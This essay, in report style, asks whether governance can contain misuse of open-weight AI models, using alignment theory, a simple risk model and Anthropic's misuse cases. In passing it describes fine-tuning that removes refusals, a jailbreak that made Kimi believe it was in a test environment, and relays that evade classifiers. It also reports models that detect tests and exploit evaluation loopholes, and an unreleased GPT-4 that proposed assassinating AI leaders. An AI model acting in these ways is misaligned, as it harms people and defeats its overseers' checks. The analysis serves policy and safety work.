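# Open-Weight AI Models and the Assumption That Governance Will Handle Misuse

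## Obedient models, public weights and who is meant to deal with misuse

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often billions of them, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all released open-weight models, but most of the capable ones now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. It adds that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device.

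The spread of these models challenges an assumption behind much technical research on AI safety, which is that governance will deal with misuse. Governance here means law, regulation, policing, and the rules that companies enforce on their own customers. Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want, and they often aim for a system that does what its operator wants. Some operators, the people or organisations that run a model and give it instructions, will want to do harm. Misuse occurs when a model helps them do it, and is distinct from harm caused by a model acting against its operator.

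Suppose a man wants to extort money from a hospital. He asks an AI model to write a program that spreads through the hospital's computers and locks its files until the hospital pays. What happens next depends on what the model's developer trained it to do and whose computer it runs on.

### Aligned with the operator

The narrow definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) quotes his 2018 definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano calls this intent alignment, and a model that has it can more plainly be called obedient.

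The definition concerns what the model is trying to do, so a model that misunderstands its operator or lacks the skill for the task can still be aligned with him. Obedience also does not require taking every instruction literally. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against extreme literalism, and treats the gap between what people instruct and what they intend as a proper subject for research. But the definition does not restrict what H may want. If H is the man who wants to attack the hospital, an intent-aligned model tries to write him a program that works, and may first ask about the hospital's network.

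Korinek and Balwit's paper centres on the difference between direct and social alignment. They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how that affects other people. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

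Direct and social alignment also need different remedies. Direct alignment requires working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to do it, which is largely technical work. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment will generally need outside intervention, because the operator's interests conflict with other people's. They distinguish cases where operators break existing norms from cases where AI creates a harm that no existing norm covers. Extortion is the first kind. Locking a hospital's files for ransom is already illegal, but someone has to find out who is doing it and be able to stop or punish them.

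Under this division of labour, technical research makes AI do what operators want and governance deals with harmful operators. Readers can easily overstate how much anyone has promised about governance. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano restated intent alignment and guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which helps explain why he works on it. Asked about other dangers, he said there were "a lot of non-alignment risks associated with AI." The ones that scared him most involved humanity losing its way as it works out what it wants. He treated these problems as separate from alignment and gave no assurance that anyone would solve them.

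Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* makes a stronger claim. It defines a safe system as one that applies its efforts in the way its users would want, and an efficient system as one that is as cheap and effective as any other that people could build. If AI can be both, the essay argues, then "we have addressed the most serious concerns about AI risk," however badly society coordinates. The essay does assign work to society, such as agreements among researchers and between states to keep unsafe AI out of use. But a model that faithfully wrote the extortionist's program would count as safe under this definition, and none of the essay's social measures is aimed at him. This early division between technical and social work therefore left society to guard against failed alignment but not against misuse.

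### Why developers might aim at obedience

An obedient AI will obey bad people too, but the alternative is to give it good values and let it act on them. Seth Herd argues in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that this is much harder. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work humans can.) Nobody knows how to state human values precisely enough for a machine to act on them indefinitely. The makers of an instruction-following system avoid that problem because people can decide what they want as they go along.

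Herd also thinks obedience is more forgiving of mistakes. He compares an obedient AI to a good employee. An employee told to set up a European division consults the boss before committing the company to an elaborate plan, even if he is sure the plan would work. If he is told to raise sales of one product, he does not do it by taking sales from another. Such an AI would check before doing anything consequential, answer questions about how it interprets its orders, and stop when told to. Its overseers could then find and fix flaws in an early version, provided that AI improves over months or years and not overnight. They might not get that chance with an AI that acted on its own slightly wrong idea of the good. Herd expects the people in charge of AGI projects to find obedience attractive, and so to try it whether or not it is wise.

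He acknowledges that obedience leaves power with humans, who may be vicious, and he thinks the most likely outcome is that technical alignment succeeds while "societal alignment" fails. The good future he can see depends on limiting AGI to one or a few systems. Publishing the weights of such a system would remove that limit, so his case for obedience is weakest where weights are public.

Herd's essay is a forecast about future systems, argued from first principles, so it is not evidence of what AI companies do now. Current models are not purely obedient. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the common aim of making them helpful, honest and harmless, where harmless means withholding dangerous output even from a user who wants it. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers from a model. The developer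 uses their ratings to train a second model to score answers, then trains the original model to produce answers that score well. If raters mark down answers that help with extortion, the model learns to refuse such requests.

Christiano has been uneasy about calling this kind of training alignment. In a reply to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen Casper quotes his worry that people who dislike very cautious models will come to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive." Whatever the training is called, developers use it to help stop the extortionist. It teaches the model to refuse some requests, but the model keeps its general ability to do what users ask. If someone removes the trained refusals, the result is close to the obedient model of the 2018 definition.

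### What people get when they download a model

For most purposes, an open-weight model can be defined as one whose weights anyone can download, though the weights are of no use without a way to run them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a stricter definition that requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. With these, a person can use their own hardware to compute everything the model would compute.

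People often call open-weight models open-source, but that label has stricter requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most publicly released models are better described as open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and the data. The distinction matters a good deal to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less to an extortionist, who can use the finished model without rebuilding it.

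A closed model runs on the machines of its developer or a licensed host, and users can reach it only by sending requests to that company's service over the internet. Some arrangements fall between this and a public download. For instance, some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with the answer the trainer wants, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. Developers use it to make a model polite, good at tax law, or unwilling to help with crimes. It works just as well for making a model willing to help with them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further fine-tuning can cheaply overwrite the behaviour that safety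 training instils. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect its customers' examples and test the resulting model, but nobody inspects what a person does to a copy on his own machine.

### The same request in two places

The man targeting the hospital first tries a closed model. He opens an account and types his request, and the model refuses. When he rewords it as a question from a security consultant, the model may comply. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), leading closed developers often combine training with content classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous material, and with enforcement of their rules on acceptable use. So a classifier may block an answer the model would have given. The company may also notice a pattern in his requests and close his account or report him.

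CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts the September 2026 news that people had used Anthropic's Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development." Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so in part because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

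He then downloads an open-weight model and gives it the same request, which never leaves his computer. No company reads the request, he has no account that could be closed, and no classifier screens what he does unless he installs one. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper in comments to CBS News. He said some companies control how you deal with the helper, while others let you take it home and do whatever you like with it.

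Cappos went on to call the safeguards on an open-weight model "effectively meaningless." A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and his description doesn't distinguish between two kinds. Some safeguards, such as the classifier and the account, are separate from the weights and stay with the company. The trained refusal is part of the weights, so every copy includes it. An unaltered download may well refuse the extortionist just as the hosted model did, but he can now retrain it until it stops refusing, or find a copy that someone else has retrained. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

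Downloading a model also changes who its operator is. On a hosted service, the company runs the model and the customer gives the instructions, so a model can obey a company that forbids extortion and refuse a customer who wants help with it. An extortionist who runs a downloaded copy fills both roles. The model then has no other party to obey, and the developer cannot become one again because, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control once the weights are out.

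### What governance has left to work with

Police can still trace the ransom payment and arrest the man, with or without an AI company's help. This is control of use, meaning governance that monitors, limits or punishes individual uses of a model. A government could also act earlier by deciding whether developers may publish a given model's weights at all, which is control of release. The hospital, for its part, can keep copies of its files where no intruder can reach them. This is a form of resilience, because it reduces the harm from the attack whichever tool the attacker used.

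How much governance needs to do depends on how much the model helped him. Uplift is the improvement in a person's success at a task that comes from having the model. It may be very small for a skilled programmer and large for a novice. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, so if criminals can already buy a working program of this kind, another model that can write one may add almost nothing. Tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the model, would also matter if developers could raise it enough to defeat people like him. Hedlin notes that open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones. This open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in a downloadable one, gives hospitals time to prepare.

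Defenders also have reasons to want public weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, and that the company then turned to open-weight models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers have. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

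Ransomware is also a fairly easy case for governance. The victim knows at once that something has happened, the criminal has to collect the money somehow, and good backups undo much of the damage. None of this would be true of an engineered pathogen. A conclusion about extortion may therefore not hold for biological weapons, and a single verdict on open-weight models would hide the difference. The question is which capabilities, if any, governance can't keep from being misused once a model's weights are public.

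## What the assumption claims and when open release would defeat it

"Governance will handle misuse" is too vague to test. Almost any outcome short of catastrophe could count as handling it, and governance covers everything from a company closing an account to a hospital backing up its files. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to specify a kind of harm, how much of it is tolerable, and what will prevent the rest.

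### Three things governance might do

People who assume governance will handle misuse might mean control of use, in which companies or the authorities notice harmful uses of AI and stop or punish enough of them. Releasing a model's weights directly weakens this control because the company can no longer monitor how the model is used, though the police can still investigate.

They might instead mean control of release, in which governments and developers keep dangerous weights from the public. This control is working if developers publish the models that give little help in making a pathogen and hold back the ones that give a lot, however many models people download. So a critic who cites open-weight models also has to argue that somebody will publish a dangerous one and that nobody will prevent it.

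Or they might mean resilience, which includes vaccines, software patches and backups. Publishing a model leaves these in place, and the people who work on them can download it too. The critic needs to show that attackers gain more from the model than defenders do, or get it before the defences are ready.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends measures of all three kinds against what it calls the bad principal problem. The principal is whoever an AI system is aligned with. Someone who has the weights can cheaply become the principal, and better alignment then makes the model help with that person's crimes instead of refusing. The recommended measures include limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models, criminal penalties, and using AI to patch software before attackers find the flaws.

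They think keeping malicious people from getting other developers' weights matters more than stopping those people from training powerful models of their own, which cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. They discuss punishment and hardening only briefly because, they say, these help against misuse in general. They leave open how well either would work after the weights got out.

A defender of the assumption doesn't need all three to succeed. If everyone had immunity to a pathogen, it would hardly matter who could make it. An objector therefore has to show that the three together fall short for the same capability.

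### The objection, premise by premise

Take some serious harm, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. The case against relying on governance then runs as follows:

1. Some people want to cause this harm and would try if they thought they could.
2. A model that did what they asked would raise their chance of success well beyond what existing tools allow.
3. Somebody will publish the weights of such a model, and no authority will prevent it.
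4. People who have the weights can remove the trained refusals and run the model unobserved.
5. Police and regulators who can't see the model in use will miss too many of these people.
6. Defences will not come soon enough, or work well enough, to make up for that.
7. The harm that remains is more than society should accept.

If all seven premises hold, governance will not handle the misuse of AI for this harm. The first six are empirical. Researchers can test directly whether refusals can be removed from a model, and they can measure uplift, though with more difficulty. The premises about publication and defences are forecasts of what companies and governments will do, and a government that believes such a forecast may pass a law that makes it false. The last premise is a value judgement. Few people would dispute it for a pathogen that could kill millions, but it is much less obvious for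 spam.

Taking each premise from a different harm can easily make the objection look stronger than it is. For example, the willing attackers might come from terrorism, the uplift from hacking, and the ease of removing refusals from small chat models. The objection also needs all six of its empirical premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. For a pathogen, though, a 26% chance that governance fails would be alarming, so someone who relies on governance needs much more than a reasonable doubt about one of the premises.

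To draw advice for alignment researchers from this conclusion, a critic would also have to show that some target other than obedience would work better once the weights were public.

### How much governance has to stop

Several of the premises contain words like "enough" and "too many". A simple model gives them numbers:

expected successful attacks a year = N × s × (1 − c)

N is the number of people who try in a year, s is their chance of success if nobody stops them, and c is the share of attempts that governance stops. For an attack that kills many people, c should include only attempts stopped beforehand, because an arrest afterwards doesn't prevent the deaths. All figures in the cases below are invented.

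Suppose 200 people a year attempt a mass-casualty attack, and each would have a 2% chance of succeeding if nobody intervened. Without governance, an average of four attacks a year would succeed. If society will tolerate an average of at most one successful attack a century, or 0.01 a year, governance can miss only 0.01 ÷ 4, or 0.25%, of attempts, so c must be at least 99.75%. At 200 attempts a year, that allows one miss every two years.

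Now suppose a million people a year try a small online fraud. Without governance, one in twenty would succeed and take $200 from each victim, for a total of $10 million. If governance stops half the attempts, the loss falls to $5 million, with 25,000 victims. Stopping the same share of mass-casualty attacks would still leave two a year, but for fraud it clearly does some good, and each further improvement will do a little more.

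Whether governance handles misuse therefore depends on how bad a single success would be. It also depends on what c would have been without public weights, since governance misses some crimes anyway. Suppose that while a model is available only as a hosted service, the company's monitoring stops 90% of mass-casualty attempts, and the police stop 97.5% of the remainder. Together they let through 0.25% of attempts (10% of 2.5%), which just meets the target. If the developer publishes the weights, the company's monitoring no longer stops any attempts. The police still stop 97.5%, but the expected number of attacks rises from one a century to one a decade.

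Publication may also change s, by giving people help they could not get before. With 200 attempts a year and the same target of 0.01 successes, the share that governance must stop varies like this:

| Chance of success if nobody intervenes (s) | Successes a year without governance | Share governance must stop (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 75% |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 97.5% |
| 2% | 4 | 99.75% |

If a model with its refusals removed raised attackers' chance of success from 0.02% to 2%, police who had been good enough would be far from adequate, even if they did their jobs as well as before. Resilience can lower s again, and it can also make each success less harmful, which would let society tolerate more of them. A model that adds almost nothing to s leaves governance about as adequate as it was, unless attackers had been relying on a hosted service where someone could catch them.

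The formula treats N as fixed, which is a serious limitation. Better enforcement can reduce N as well as raise c, because people who expect the police to catch them may not try. The formula therefore understates how well governance works against crimes committed for money, though deterrence has much less effect on someone who is prepared to die.

Multiplying averages can understate the risk, because a high arrest rate may only mean that the police are good at catching incompetent attackers. Suppose 190 of the 200 attackers have no chance of success and the other ten are skilled, with a 40% chance each. The average is still 2%. If the police stop all the incompetent attackers and five of the skilled ones, c is 97.5% and the formula gives 0.1 successful attacks a year. The true expectation is two a year, because the five remaining attackers each have a 40% chance.

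Attempts can also be correlated. An average of 0.01 attacks a year could mean one attack every hundred years, or ten attacks in a single year every thousand years, when someone circulates a method that works. Ten attacks in a year might overwhelm hospitals that could cope with one.

Nobody knows N for the worst harms. Banks and police can at least count fraud complaints, but people attempt mass-casualty attacks so rarely that the invented figure of 200 could as easily have been 2 or 2,000, which would make the required c 75% or 99.975%.

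### Destructive power in many hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what happens when N includes nearly everyone. The paper is about technology in general, and its central thought experiment concerns nuclear weapons. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could have made a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

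He thinks secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have found the method themselves. A ban on glass or metal would have been nearly impossible to enforce. Most people would never have made such a bomb, but a few would have, out of hatred, madness or curiosity, or for extortion, and they could have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act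 to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Two of Bostrom's variations show why severity matters. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorist groups would be more dangerous than they are now, but most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team with the same effort can produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. He thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years. N, s and c could be the same in both cases, but governance that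 was good enough for the first would be useless in the second.

Bostrom is also sceptical about deterrence. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any threat of punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would fall short even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

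Persuading people not to want destruction doesn't help much either. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from a technology of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one, a hundred or ten thousand, and he suggests treating each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six factors of ten, halving changes the outcome in only 5 to 10% of cases. In the formula, halving N halves the expected number of attacks, but if a single attack would be enough and thousands of people are willing, halving their number still leaves far too many.

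That leaves stopping people before they act. To show what this could require, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for signs that the wearer is preparing an act of mass destruction. He calculates that such a system would cost about $140 a person each year, or under 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the downsides, which he regards as well known, and warns readers not to infer that they are minor. Robin Hanson had responded to the idea a year before the paper's publication, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

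Some of Bostrom's other measures are much milder. If a dangerous technology at first needs rare expertise and special equipment, screening the people who work in the relevant laboratories could reduce the risk appreciably for the first few years, and that time could be used for other countermeasures. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they protect against, or as soon after as possible.

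If a downloadable model gave novices the expertise that only specialists used to have, screening the specialists would no longer be enough, and defenders would have less time. But the model would not give novices a laboratory. Bostrom's bomb is so dangerous because its ingredients are in every home, and he calls restricting materials and equipment "a great way" to reduce some lesser threats. His argument supports the objection to open weights only for harms where missing knowledge is the obstacle, or where everything else is easy to get.

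### If AGI keeps spreading

Seth Herd's case for building AI that follows instructions depended on keeping AGI to one or a few systems. His *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) considers what happens if that fails. It starts by supposing that alignment works and that the first AGIs obey the people in charge of them, partly because those people like power.

Herd considers whether the first group to have AGI would use it to stop anyone else from building one, which he calls a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly slowly, this would be difficult. The group might have to sabotage rival projects through their software and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. If nobody does, more and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves, with each improvement making the next one easier.

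Herd argues that the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a growing number of players. In this game, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. When people play it repeatedly, they can punish an attacker in the next round, but here there may not be a next round. Someone could tell their AGI to hide and build factories that can copy themselves. The AGI could then make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons until it has one that will work. Better network security wouldn't protect against this, because the preparation happens out of sight. Herd compares the situation to the nuclear standoff, which humanity has survived so far with only nine nuclear powers.

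He asked readers to convince him he was wrong, and changed the essay after they replied. He now thinks the danger is so obvious that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGI spreads. He also thinks humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, "but not indefinitely" unless those systems find ways to cooperate that nobody has yet thought of. None of his readers' proposals seemed workable to him, though he says coordination is not really his field. He hopes for a global moratorium whose leaders share the benefits of AGI widely and use their obedient AI to work out how to build an AI with good values.

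These concessions weaken Herd's forecast that AGI will spread, but not his view of what would happen if it did. Publishing the weights of a self-improving AGI would be about the fastest way to spread it. His remaining hope therefore depends on whoever builds AGI first enforcing control over release.

Herd's least secure step is the claim that the first to attack probably wins. In Eli Tyre's more systematic version of the argument, which Herd quotes, this step requires that conflict between AGIs favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that the decisive weapons be cheap to develop or easy to develop in secret. Tyre calls these assumptions very reasonable, but nobody has evidence from real conflicts between AGIs. People who download the same weights also have different amounts of computing power. A government that ran far more copies of the model might find and stop a lone attacker,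 unless hiding turned out to be as easy as Herd supposes. Since the argument depends on AI that can improve itself in secret, it offers little guidance about extortion or fraud.

Keeping AGI in a few hands has its own dangers. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger says that aligning AI with its users might produce something like anarchy, while aligning it with its developers would concentrate power to an extreme degree. He thinks neither solves the problem, though he allows that if AI spread smoothly enough, people might adapt their norms in time. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that even if the whole world agreed to deploy only intent-aligned systems, whoever controlled them would essentially control the world's productive capacity.

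### Misuse of an aligned AI is not an alignment failure

Many alignment researchers would accept much of this and say it is no criticism of their work. If an obedient model helps someone kill a million people, that is a catastrophe, but the model was still aligned on the narrow definition because it did what its operator wanted.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, defends this use of the word in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* (2023). She argues that perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which is not enough to make AI good for the world. Engineers who want to know why something went wrong need to distinguish a model that ignored its instructions from one that carried out terrible ones. If "aligned" meant "good", they would have no word for the first problem.

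Critics of the division of labour object that whether a technical advance is safe always depends on who uses it. An obedient coding assistant, for example, can help its user build an unsafe AGI. One reply is that, by definition, people would have aligned the assistant in this case and things would have gone wrong anyway. Another is that it can be reasonable to work on obedience without knowing how others will apply it. Someone might think AI is much more likely to destroy the world because nobody managed to specify a safe goal than because it obeyed the wrong people. On that view, the work would help in expectation even if it sometimes helped a criminal.

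The first reply settles what a word covers. A researcher who makes models obedient hasn't failed because someone misuses one, just as a locksmith hasn't failed because a burglar locks his own door. But the division of labour also assumes that someone else will prevent misuse, and defining the researcher's job doesn't make that happen. There is reason to worry that it won't. *Alignment is not all you need* describes global coordination as slow and hard to agree on when defectors stand to gain a great deal. It says that controlling computing power offers some hope of enforcing rules, but reports little practical action.

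Public weights affect the strength of the reply about priorities, because it depends on how many of the wrong people a model will obey, and after publication there is no host to turn any of them away. Guest and colleagues point out that alignment can then help a malicious operator by making the system both more useful to him and less likely to cause an accident that he would also want to avoid. They still conclude that alignment work is very beneficial overall, provided that people take precautions such as limiting access to powerful weights. Someone who expects those precautions to fail can't rely on that conclusion without further argument.

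The narrow definition also misleads people who forget that it is narrow. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, many researchers mean only intent alignment when they call a model "pretty aligned". Guest and colleagues give an example of how little this can tell an outsider about safety. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to its users before training it to be harmless. A tester of the earlier version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, named some, and gave reasons for each. That version, which OpenAI never intended to release, was more aligned with its user's intent than the public one.

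## Which controls still reach a user after the weights are downloaded

Most controls on misuse depend on a company standing between the model and its users, and a developer gives up that position by publishing the weights.

Many people who use open-weight models don't own the hardware to run them, so they pay an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own or rented machines and sells access over the internet. An inference provider can choose to filter content, log use and ban users, much as the developer of a closed model can, but nobody can do this when the model runs on a user's private hardware.

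| Control | Open weights on an inference provider's service | Open weights on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Weakened: the provider decides whether to run them | Disappear |
| Identity checks | Weakened: the provider knows who pays, if the details are genuine | Disappear |
| Usage logs | Weakened: the provider may keep them, but the developer has none | Disappear, apart from traces on the user's own disk |
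| Account bans | Weakened: a banned customer can go to another provider | Disappear |
| Patches | Weakened: they take effect when the provider installs them | Weakened: the user can decline them |
| Recall | Weakened: every provider would have to withdraw the model | Disappears |
| Licence terms | Survive: the provider is a business that the developer can sue | Survive on paper, but the developer rarely knows whom to sue |
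| Labels on generated content | Weakened: the provider may add them | Disappear if the user doesn't want them |

### Controls that need someone in the middle

Classifiers that screen prompts and answers can run alongside any model, and anyone can get one, but nothing compels an inference provider to use one. For *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, George Balston reviewed the published documentation of five prominent providers: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI. None documented a mandatory classifier on every prompt and answer. Where they offered classifiers, customers could generally configure them or had to add them themselves. A provider may run filters that it doesn't document, but many providers serve the same models, so a determined criminal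 can look for one that runs none, or for a new one if he is banned.

Usage logs can become evidence in court. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could produce them because they were stored on its servers. The article treats this as a reason for businesses to run open-weight models themselves, and a law firm or hospital might agree. Police investigating a poisoning would want similar records, but if the poisoner ran the model at home, they would have only the records he had not deleted.

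Labels on generated content also depend on whoever runs the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a hosted service can add watermarks or metadata to text and images as it generates them. Anyone running their own copy can skip that step, and fine-tuning can remove any marking the developer trained into the weights. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, so a developer that releases its weights acknowledges these limits.

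Developers can still patch an open-weight model after release, but adopting the patch is voluntary. According to Tse and colleagues, a host can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where people downstream adopt it. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6, getting it to ignore its restrictions without altering the weights. Mindgard did this by interfering with the model's standing instructions and convincing it that it was running in a secure test environment. The company told Moonshot but had not heard back at the time of the report. Even a quick fix would have protected only operators who chose to install it, and anyone who wanted to use the flaw would have kept the old version.

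A licence still applies after the weights are downloaded because it is a legal condition attached to them, but it may not forbid much. Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* notes that Chinese developers publish leading models under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, standard permissive software licences that don't prohibit harmful uses. A stricter licence would do little to deter someone already planning a murder. It could do more to constrain inference providers, which can be identified, located and sued for damages. For instance, a developer could require any company that offers its model commercially to use a filter.

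### What Anthropic's monitoring found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what a closed developer can learn about misuse. It includes the five biological cases behind the September news about Claude.

In the first, a classifier blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help with vaccine design, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic therefore investigated, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange, and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their traffic through the United States to disguise its origin and used a service that kept no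 record of the content. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. In this case, account monitoring exposed and interrupted the operation but did not end it. Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of the scientists in the five cases intended harm.

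In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. A company that serves several models can keep its best one away from a worrying project without having to catch the person behind it, but nobody can do this once that person has downloaded the best model.

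Filters did much less in the other three cases. A customer of an unauthorised reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the work. Two other projects concerned toxins, and the classifiers allowed most of that work too. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds that might be medicines. It concludes that safe access to such capabilities requires evidence about who the user is and some data retention, but an open-weight developer has neither.

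We can't tell from these cases what share of dangerous attempts monitoring stops. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but nobody knows how many it missed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that oversight works, although it did report the operator who came back, which a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left out.

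A case in Mali is a more direct example of what a ban can't reach. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform can write a dossier on the owner of any phone number, using a language model on the agency's own premises. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, so he could no longer use it to write software, but the platform kept running.

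RUSI observes that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models. This is limited evidence that people misuse open-weight models less, because much of the documentation comes from closed developers, who can see what their customers do. If the same people had used downloaded models, their misuse might have gone unreported.

### Why a release can't be taken back

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government was worried about national security and disagreed with the company over a possible jailbreak. According to a University of Surrey press release, Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone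 until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. The recall was crude and cut off users in allied countries without warning, but it worked. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, people would have had three days to copy them before the directive, which would not have disabled those copies.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has already released. This makes mistakes in testing more serious, and they are getting harder to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before deployment. If the developer of a closed model discovers one a month later, it can add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an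 open-weight model can publish a warning and a safer version, but malicious users will also learn from the warning which version to keep.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) focuses on hacking and identifies significant gaps in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice.

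### Taking down the files

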